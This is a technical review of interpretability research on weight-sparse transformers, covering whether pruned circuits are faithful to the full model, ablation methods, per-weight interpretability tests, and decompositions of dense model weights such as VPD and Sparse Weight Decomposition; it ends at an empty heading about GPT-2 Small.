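*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mainly tests whether the pruned circuits match what the models compute, but it also provides code that trains sparse models about three times faster and can use several processors at once. The speedup is useful for small experiments, but the original gap was at least a hundredfold.

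Methods that make something other than the weights sparse have produced larger gains in scale. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that software that skips inactive units speeds up models with around a billion parameters by more than 20%. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses a mixture of experts to make a readable design more efficient. Gao and colleagues also want to combine weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, partly because leaving most blocks unused on each input might reduce superposition.

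In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the effect of sparse activity without sparse weights. They trained five-layer models on children's stories and, in the main model, let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active for each token. A language model then wrote descriptions of these neurons, which predicted with 87% accuracy when the neurons would be active. Descriptions of neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well were 61% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

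The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to meet the same standard. The median was 12. But each circuit explains only one prompt, while Gao and colleagues' circuits cover every example of a task. The weights here are also dense, so a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections.

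Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to see how much extra width makes up for sparser activity. With M as the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and K as the number of active neurons, their results roughly follow

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. If this held for much larger models, sparse activity would require far fewer computing resources than sparse weights. But the formula comes from small models trained on simple stories, all from the same random starting point, so it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

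Some kinds of sparsity may not require training from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing language models further to use fewer attention links between tokens, while trying to preserve their performance. In a small model that adds two-digit numbers, limiting these links produced much simpler attention patterns. This makes it easier to see which tokens affect each other, but the layers that process the information at each token can stay as dense as before.

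## Are the small circuits what the model really computes?

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by searching for the fewest nodes that could still do a task. The search does not test whether those nodes do the task the same way the whole model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the work on a smaller scale and found small, readable circuits that misdescribed the model.

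### The same result in English

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were wider and had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The models had three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model has to continue with "he". After a female name, it has to continue with "she".
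- **Two names:** After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it has to choose "her", because the pronoun refers to the first name.
- **Questions:** It has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The comparison is rough because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

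Drori's work is stronger than the original in one respect, because it counted nodes. Gao and colleagues mainly counted edges, and removing most of a network's weights lowers that count automatically. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows that this drop can be misleading. Removing 90% of the weights from a trained image model left its circuits with about one-ninth as many weights as the dense model's, but they took up no smaller a share of the weights that remained.

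The circuits also looked readable. In the question circuit, one node is positive on words such as "why", "do" and "can" and negative on pronouns. An attention head averages this node's value over the sentence, giving more weight to earlier words. Suppose the first of two words gets 60% of the attention and the second 40%. Then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2, so the head's output can distinguish a question from a statement by word order. Drori suspects this account is incomplete, because the attention only roughly declines with position.

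These readings use activations from the pruned model, in which only the circuit's nodes still vary. Drori then looked at what the same nodes do in the full model.

### Four ways the circuits went wrong

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" answer a probability of more than 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size partly distinguishes the real task from the invented one. But 30 nodes is a small circuit, and someone who found it without knowing the task was invented might have tried to explain it. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar searches on networks with random weights got good results on image tasks.

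**A missing attention pattern.** The pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full model, the last token attends strongly to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. It still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In "when mia was at the park,", which has seven tokens including the comma, equal attention shrinks a value of 1 at the name to 0.14, but the sign stays correct. According to Drori, the full model could not have worked this way. The circuit therefore leaves out the step the full model uses to find the name.

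**Nodes that change meaning.** One node in a two-name circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model, but positive on male names in the full one. Pruning away a term that is the same for all names could explain this. For example, the node might compute N − F, where N is 1 on any name and F is 1 on female names, giving 1 on male names and 0 on female ones. If pruning removes N, the values become 0 and −1. The node still separates the genders by the same amount, but its label has to change.

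The mismatch between the pruned and full models is harder to explain away for two other nodes. In the pruned model, the first node's value at the end of the prompt tracks the gender of the first name, and the second node's value separates questions from statements. In the full model, the first node's value at that position doesn't depend on the first name, and the second node's doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question, so neither can have the function that the circuit suggests.

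**The wrong rule.** For the two-name task, Drori pruned only on prompts where the names had opposite genders. Two rules fit these prompts. The first uses the gender of the first name, and the second uses the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

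The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented only the second rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently.

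SINDy gave a similarly wrong result when the data covered only the settled flow past a cylinder, because two different sets of terms fitted that data. Adding same-gender prompts would probably fix the error in Drori's case, but only because Drori already knew which rule to exclude.

The choice of prompts also matters in ordinary language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found on one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. A good score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

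Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as ones with different sentence structures. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

### Why the search can mislead

The search scores circuits only on low task loss and few nodes. A circuit that gets the right answer by a method the model doesn't use therefore scores just as well as one that uses the model's own method, and it scores better if it is smaller.

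The search can create a new route by removing nodes that oppose each other. Suppose four nodes add 2, 3, −3 and −1 to the model's preference for the right answer, for a total of 1. If the search keeps only the first node, the preference rises to 2, so the one-node circuit does better than the full model. The full model still depends on the second node, even though the circuit does well without it. Removing only that node from the full model would change the total to −2 and make the model choose the wrong answer.

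Normalisation provides another way. Before each layer, and again before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square. If pruning makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left. Take a stream with four channels, where the first favours the right answer:

| | Stream | Root mean square | First channel after dividing |
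|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (2, 6, 6, 6) | 5.29 | 0.38 |
| Pruned circuit | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 2 |

The circuit produces only a tenth of the original signal, but the signal ends up about five times as strong. Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in the pruned models just before the final normalisation.

To prevent this, Drori ran the full model, saved the numbers it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the first channel would then be only 0.04. With this change, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss, so the original circuits were small partly because of the rescaling.

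Freezing the normalisation did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. With it frozen, the circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising. One possible reason is that the search used the same settings for all 100 runs on a given model and task. A lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run, so the runs are not fully independent.

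### What should replace a removed node?

Gao and colleagues fixed removed nodes at their average values. Drori found that setting them to zero instead gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison, and used zero for the rest of the project. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

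The normalisation may explain part of Drori's result. A node fixed at its average still adds a constant to the stream, which helps keep the stream at its usual size, whereas a node fixed at zero adds nothing, so the normalisation can amplify the rest of the stream more. This difference also limits how far the four tests apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, since Drori ran them on circuits found by fixing nodes at zero rather than at their averages.

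Other work confirms that the choice matters. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and identified six ways in which ablation experiments often differ. Measured faithfulness depended heavily on such details, and with a more precise method, two of the circuits were much less faithful than reported. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the circuits of sparse image models were slightly larger than the dense model's when removed nodes took their average values. When removed nodes instead took values from other images, the circuits were still larger for a model with 70% of its weights removed, but the difference was no longer clear for one with 90% removed.

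*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each removed node with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. Drori's results are a reason for caution, because replacing removed nodes with zeros also made circuits smaller for a given loss, but those circuits turned out to be misleading.

### How much damage does this do?

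Drori blames the pruning method and says the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model's weights are still mostly zero, even if the circuit chosen from them is a bad one. But the main measurement in favour of sparse training is the size of circuits found by pruning, and that measurement is now uncertain. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the circuit search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

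It is hard to measure how well a circuit captures what the model really computes. Drori removed each node on its own, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, with no clear meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep the activations in their normal range. A circuit that leaves out such nodes may still be a fair account of how the model does the task.

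Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They showed that performance collapses without the circuit, and they wrote that only some form of the stricter swapping test would give full confidence. Showing that the circuit is necessary helps, but it would not have caught most of the problems Drori found. For example, the value nodes in the pronoun circuit carry information about gender that the full model probably uses. Removing them would therefore hurt the model, and the circuit would pass the necessity test even though it leaves out the attention pattern.

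Gao and colleagues also argue that using averages is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because pushing a model into unusual states should harm it much more often than help it. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but less reassuring when a search tries many combinations and keeps the one that works best, because it will tend to find the rare combinations that help.

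Their bracket-counting circuit has better support, because they used it to predict mistakes that the full model then made. A similar test on same-gender prompts showed that Drori's circuits had the wrong rule. The most convincing evidence for a pruned circuit is therefore a correct prediction of how the unpruned model behaves on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

### Letting an opponent choose what to remove

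A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggested changing the ablation instead of freezing the normalisation. The usual test removes every node outside the circuit at once. The commenter proposed removing random subsets of those nodes, or using a second search, called an adversary, to find the subset whose removal raises the loss most. A faithful circuit should still work in either case, since the nodes outside it are supposed to be irrelevant.

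In the example with contributions of 2, 3, −3 and −1, the one-node circuit fails this test because the total becomes −2 when the adversary removes only the second node. A circuit with the first two nodes passes because the total stays between 1 and 5 whatever the adversary does with the other two.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how large the difference can be in a real model. The researchers split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components and looked for the ones it needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search found six components that raised this to 0.895, but when an adversary chose which of the other components to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 components, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.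 In their announcement of the paper, the researchers say that this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

The six components match the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit almost exactly. One pathway carries the information that the princess is female, and the other responds to "lost" by promoting a pronoun. The six components also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They leave out the parts of the model that keep it from predicting other answers. A small circuit like this can correctly describe the main route to an answer without describing the full computation.

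An adversary can also be too strict a test, because it may put the model into states that never occur on real text. The commenter notes that an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. To limit this, the adversary must make one choice for a whole batch of examples rather than one for each example.

### Testing one weight at a time

The single-weight test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids both pruning and hand-written tasks. The rest of the model stays complete, so there are no other missing parts to cancel the weight's effect. To score a rule for when the weight matters, they measure the model's loss four times on the same text:

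- L₀, with the model intact
- L₁, with the weight removed everywhere
- L₂, with the weight restored only where the rule applies
- L₃, with the weight restored only where the rule doesn't apply

They then calculate:

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage that the weight repairs where the rule applies, and inverse is the share it repairs everywhere else. A rule needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass.

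For example, removing one weight from Gao and colleagues' sparse model raises the loss by 0.00042. The best rule for this weight is that the current token is `import` or `from`. If the intact model's loss is 2.34000, removing the weight raises it to 2.34042. Restoring the weight only on those two tokens brings the loss back to 2.34000, so recovery is 1. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves the loss at 2.34042, so inverse is 0. The score is min(1, 1 − 0) = 1, as we would expect for a weight that matters only on those two tokens.

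A weaker rule for one weight in Drori's sparse model is that the token is "would" or "could". Its recovery is 0.27 and its inverse is 0.73, so its score is 0.27. Most of the weight's effect occurs in cases the rule doesn't cover.

A rule that applied at random to a share p of positions would score about p. No rule may apply to more than half of all positions, so a random rule would score at most about 0.5, well below 0.75. In the published examples, recovery and inverse usually add up to about 1, so the inverse adds little information, and the limit of one half is the main protection against vague rules.

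The share of nonzero weights that pass depends heavily on how much new text the rule has to work on:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

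The abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns but lies between the last column and the other two. The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the results on one new sample. The last column is the safest to rely on, because a weight passes in it only if its average score is high and clearly better than chance.

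The stricter test also widens the gap between Drori's two models. The sparse model's pass rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times across ten samples. Real differences between weights account for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia, where the rest depends on which text the researchers used.

### Why most weights fail

Even in Gao and colleagues' model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. Removing some of them changes the loss by less than a millionth, which is too small to separate from numerical error, so a rule can pass or fail by accident. But most of the influential weights fail too, so small effects can't fully explain the failures.

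Another reason is that the rules are short pieces of Python that look only at the text near a token, so they can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The range of text they can use matters. For one weight that helps stop the model from closing a string too early, the best score was −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also look back eight tokens. A richer set of rules, or a better language model to write them, would probably explain more weights. Changing the language model moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change how the models ranked.

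Some weights may serve several functions, or none that people could describe. Gao and colleagues' string circuit includes a neuron that detects single quotation marks, and the best rule for one of that neuron's input weights scores only 0.34. The circuit is easy to understand on its own task, but this neuron also receives signals that a short rule doesn't capture.

Looking at weights can still correct a label given to a whole neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but only the 20 strongest have effects large enough to study. Six of these 20 inputs respond to speech verbs. Three respond to words such as "thought" and "believed" and lower the neuron's activation, which helps separate speaking from thinking. Another seven respond to punctuation. The label "speech verbs" describes the neuron's strongest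 activations but leaves out much of how the neuron produces them.

This test removes one part at a time, so it can miss weights that make up for each other's loss. The new samples all came from the same kind of text as the original, so nobody has tested whether the rules hold on unfamiliar text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of a sparse model's weights are interpretable if we count the zeros, which need no explanation. But people who want to follow a computation have to read the nonzero weights, usually several in a row. If a quarter of the influential weights have a reliable description, and these are scattered at random, only about one in 64 paths through three influential weights would have a reliable description at every step.

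## Can the weights of an existing dense model be rewritten in sparse parts?

Sparse training leaves fewer weights to read, but the models people most want to understand are dense. Gao and colleagues don't expect the most advanced models to be trained with sparse weights, so researchers have to look for simple structure in those models after training. Bridges and transcoders can help, but both add a second network that may produce the same outputs through different computations. Two newer approaches rewrite the dense model's own weights. Parameter decomposition writes them as a sum of simple components, and Sparse Weight Decomposition writes each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones.

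### Weights as a sum of components

A network doesn't use all its weights on every input. If a ReLU unit outputs zero, for example, the weights leading out of it have no effect. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into components so that each input needs only a few. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
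- Removing the others, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output the same.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The method reached a whole language model in its third version. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, each component was as large as the network itself, so 1,000 components took as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used much smaller components and tested them by removing random amounts of those that an input shouldn't need. Researchers tried both versions mainly on toy models. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from 2026, adds an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination of these supposedly unneeded components to remove.

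For each weight matrix W, VPD finds vectors u and v such that

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Component c computes a single number, v_c · x, and adds that multiple of u_c to the output. It has one read direction and one write direction, like a transcoder feature. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. Δ is the part of the original matrix that the components leave out.

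A second network, trained alongside the components, gives each one an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, VPD multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be on, off or anywhere between. Δ always has an importance of 0. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

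- **Adversarial error:** how much the model's predictions change when an adversary chooses the values of r
- **Random error:** how much they change when the values of r are random
- **Importance:** the sum of gᵖ over all components, where p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training so that the sum behaves more and more like L0
- **Frequency:** the sum of gᵖ log₂(1 + n), where n is the component's total gᵖ over the batch
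- **Leftover:** the squared size of Δ

The frequency term discourages combining two unrelated jobs in one component. Suppose a component has an importance of 1 at 1,000 tokens, half of them for each job. Its frequency term is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. For two separate components, each with an importance of 1 at 500 tokens, the frequency terms add up to about 8,970. The importance term is the same either way, so the frequency term favours the split.

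### Why the adversary is needed

A decomposition can look good even when most of its components have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose it splits a single weight of 1 into one component of 1, fifty of 0.2 and fifty of −0.2. If only the first component counts as important, removing all the others together leaves the output unchanged, because the hundred small components cancel out.

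Removing components at random hardly exposes the ones that cancel, because the remaining positive and negative components still nearly cancel. The total typically changes by only about 0.6. An adversary can remove just the negative components, which raises the total from 1 to 11. To avoid that error, training has to remove the cancelling components or mark them as important, and marking them as important also incurs a penalty.

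The adversary also rules out a kind of lookup table, in which each training example has its own component, marked as important only on that example. We could reproduce every output this way without learning anything about the network. The adversary prevents this by switching the other examples' components back on. Sparse autoencoders have no such protection, which is one reason larger dictionaries split features more finely. When the number of possible components increased eightfold, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

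### What VPD found in a small language model

The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD split 24 of its matrices into components, leaving out only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. About 10,000 components were used, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token.

Keeping only those components raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The selected components therefore miss much of what it learned later. The decomposition is also fragile against an adversary that searches for harmful combinations. The researchers measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are the same. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and exceeded 25 after 160, by which point the predictions were very different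 from the original model's. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise, but they think much more robustness is achievable. For now, the components meet the third requirement only against a weak adversary.

With each method's usual training, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both had the same training goal, but some of the transcoders had then learned to work with clean activations from the original model. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on clean activations, but by about 3 on activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested, which is good evidence that its components depend less on the conditions they were trained in.

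To test readability, the researchers showed a language model several passages in which a component was important and one in which it wasn't, and asked the language model to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When importance values below 0.1 were ignored, VPD's components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features. Some components still have mixed meanings. For example, one that helps the decomposed model predict "her" after "The princess lost" responds to both women's names and scientific text.

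The components also show structure that a study of whole attention heads would miss. Many of the model's heads attend to the previous token, and one pair of components, a query and a key, produces much of this behaviour across several heads. Removing that query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect. Another pair links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is", but it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

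In another example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v". The researchers found 158 components that contribute to the answer. Removing two of them from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. It could seemingly still detect that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. The query components didn't appear to depend on the comma, so the researchers tested whether the model would also close the bracket straight after "u". Its top prediction there was ">", with a probability of 0.119. As with Gao and colleagues' predictions about long lists, reading the parts led the researchers to a prediction about the model's behaviour that they could then check.

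But each diagram behind these accounts covers only one prompt. It shows how strongly one component influences another, though not the function that connects them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram alone.

They also edited the model by hand. They found a component that is active when an emoticon begins, and changed its write direction so that the model would finish emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had deliberately picked an easy case, because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons.

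### Decomposing only what a task uses

Splitting a whole model into components takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that process chosen inputs. On those inputs, the adversary can remove Δ, so a few components have to reproduce the model's behaviour without it. On general text, Δ stays on and does the rest of the computation.

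The general text is needed because a narrow set of inputs leaves most of a component undetermined. If x₂ is always zero in the chosen inputs, a component's weight on x₂ could be anything, and removing the component could then damage the full model's output wherever x₂ isn't zero. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the general text, their components still reproduced the chosen behaviour, but removing them badly disrupted the model's behaviour on other text.

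In one test, they used the method to extract everything the same four-layer model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 components. With only these components, the model predicted CSS roughly as before, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language the divergence was at least 2, and in English the model tended to repeat "the".

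A more demanding test used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 components for these two prompts, some of them specific to one completion. Removing the components specific to a completion erased it and changed almost nothing else. They then swapped the write directions within each of two pairs of components. Afterwards the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

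The swap is some of the best evidence for parameter decomposition. Only two pairs were tested, but it worked on both, and training had not rewarded it. It suggests that a component's read direction detects one library's name and its write direction promotes an abbreviation. But the association is short and memorised, so it is much simpler than most of what a language model learns.

However, the components vary with the random starting values and the chosen inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the closest matches between two full VPD runs with different random starting values had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because if a mechanism needs two components, many different pairs add up to the same matrix, as with the small matrix that six different networks could build. In the four-layer model, the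 targeted method found 77 components for the two Python prompts, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same text. One reason is that components that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one.

The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If a model has two ways to get an answer, the pressure to use few components favours keeping one and putting the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that copies a number in two separate layers, and their method missed many of the components involved. They saw signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who used the method to erase dangerous knowledge might therefore leave a second copy in place.

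### Trouble in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with about 8 billion weights. A language model judged the components with an intruder test like the one above. These are the shares it got right, where guessing would give 0.20:

| Model | VPD | VPD with a local error term | Transcoder | Cao and colleagues' method |
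|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With VPD's components, the judge barely did better than chance on the two larger models. Counting a component as active only when its importance was above 0.01 or 0.1 didn't help much. Cao and colleagues attribute this to two problems. VPD learns from changes in the model's final predictions, which are many layers away from a matrix in the middle of a deep network. A matrix also has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. The original VPD paper says that several settings need extensive tuning, so poor tuning may also have contributed.

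Their remedy is to tie each component to a feature of the activations. A single encoder, like that of a sparse autoencoder, picks a few active features for each token, and component c is on exactly when feature c is. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

Here y is the matrix's real output, and ŷ is the output of the active components alone. r is the activations that the features have to describe, and r̂ is the features' reconstruction of them. Each component gets a direct training signal from its own matrix, and the features give people a way to interpret it. Adding only the local error ‖y − ŷ‖² to VPD gave small gains, so most of the improvement seems to come from tying the components to features.

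The components were also better for editing than VPD's. In Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues chose a feature, removed the components that affected it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. Their edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing the same number of random components, while VPD's were only 0.9 times as well targeted, slightly worse than random.

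However, the remedy gives up much of what distinguished parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues dropped the terms that make components add up to the original weights and stay removable in any combination, after finding that these terms had mixed or negative effects. They note that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and in Qwen-3-8B the transcoder did slightly better on the intruder test. The results therefore show that this kind of component can be readable in a fairly large model, but not that the model would still work if an adversary chose which components to remove.

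Cao and colleagues also split all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked at how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had traced the answer, "Mary", to a chain of attention heads. Cao and colleagues found components that match several steps in this chain. One head in the chain helps the model avoid the repeated name, and removing one query and key pair from this head greatly weakened its attention to that name. Some components were less specific than the mechanism they were meant to explain. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, although the mechanism depends on which name it is.

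### Weights as a product of sparse matrices

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the connections sparse instead of limiting how many components an input needs. It replaces each weight matrix W with a product AB, where both A and B are mostly zeros. This adds a row of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. A holds the weights from the inputs to these units, and B holds the weights from the units to the outputs.

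For example, suppose a layer has 16 nonzero weights:

- y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.1x₄
- y₂ = 4x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- y₃ = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 3x₃ + 3x₄
- y₄ = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄

The inputs only matter through two sums, p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₃ + x₄. With p and q as units, we need four connections to read the inputs and eight to write the outputs. If we also drop the three connections with a weight of 0.1, nine are left:

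- y₁ = 2p
- y₂ = 4p + q
- y₃ = 3q
- y₄ = −2q

Now p reads two inputs and writes to two outputs, while q reads two and writes to three. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original layer gives (4.2, 10, 6.2, −3.8) and the sparse version gives (4, 10, 6, −4).

Whether this is a good approximation depends on the inputs. If x₃ and x₄ are usually around 100 times as large as x₁ and x₂, a typical input is (1, 1, 100, 100). Then y₁ should be 24, but the sparse version gives 4. It would be better to keep the connection from q to y₁ and drop the one from p, which gives 20. Sparse Weight Decomposition therefore runs some text through the model and minimises the average of

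‖hW − hAB‖²

over the activations h that reach the matrix, while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Finding the best answer is NP-hard. The method improves A and B in turn, keeping the largest entries each time and refitting them, much as SINDy does with its terms.

### Comparisons with transcoders and VPD

Sparse Weight Decomposition needs very little text. Yan and colleagues fitted each method to one MLP matrix in several models, and compared circuits from versions that predicted text about equally well. These are the amounts of text behind the versions they compared, with half as many nonzero entries in A and B together as in W:

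| Model | Sparse Weight Decomposition | Transcoders | VPD variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 tokens | 2 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens | 67–134 million | 200 million |

The original VPD never predicted text well enough to be included in the comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens on GPT-2. Yan and colleagues instead used a variant that learns to reproduce the matrix's output, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. They also allowed the variant a somewhat larger error on Qwen3.5-27B.

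They then looked for circuits in tasks such as choosing a later year, completing a sentence about Mary and John, and choosing the right pronoun. They ranked the units by estimated effect and kept the top ones, fixing the rest at their average values. Sparse Weight Decomposition needed far fewer edges than the other methods to reach the same performance in every model they tested. The results were more mixed when they replaced a whole MLP layer of GPT-2, which is how people normally use transcoders.

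Much of the difference in edges comes from how the methods work. Each transcoder feature connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of the GPT-2 matrix, so it adds 3,840 edges. In one test on choosing a later year, the transcoder's circuit had 184,320 edges, or 48 features. A sparser version of Yan and colleagues' method, with a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, needed 12,303 edges. Its units average 768 edges each, so the circuit has about 16 units if they are of typical size. That is 15 times fewer edges than the transcoder's circuit, but only about three times fewer units to interpret.

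Yan and colleagues also tested whether splitting a matrix into units would be enough to keep edge counts low without sparse connections. They made two exact factorizations of the GPT-2 matrix, one using singular value decomposition, a standard method, and the other using random directions. Both gave units that connect to everything, and both needed more edges than the sparse version for the same performance. This confirms, unsurprisingly, that sparse connections account for the low edge counts.

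The number of units is more informative, because sparse connections don't automatically lower it. Sparse Weight Decomposition usually needed fewer units than the dense factors, so its units seem to suit the tasks better. But on the Mary and John task, even random directions were competitive. Random directions are unlikely to have clear meanings, so a circuit with few units can still be unreadable.

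These tests also leave the rest of the model intact, so a circuit in one matrix can't explain a whole behaviour. In a version fitted without any text, three units kept 96% of the model's performance at completing a Python function's documentation, but the other matrices were still contributing.

### Replacing all 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small

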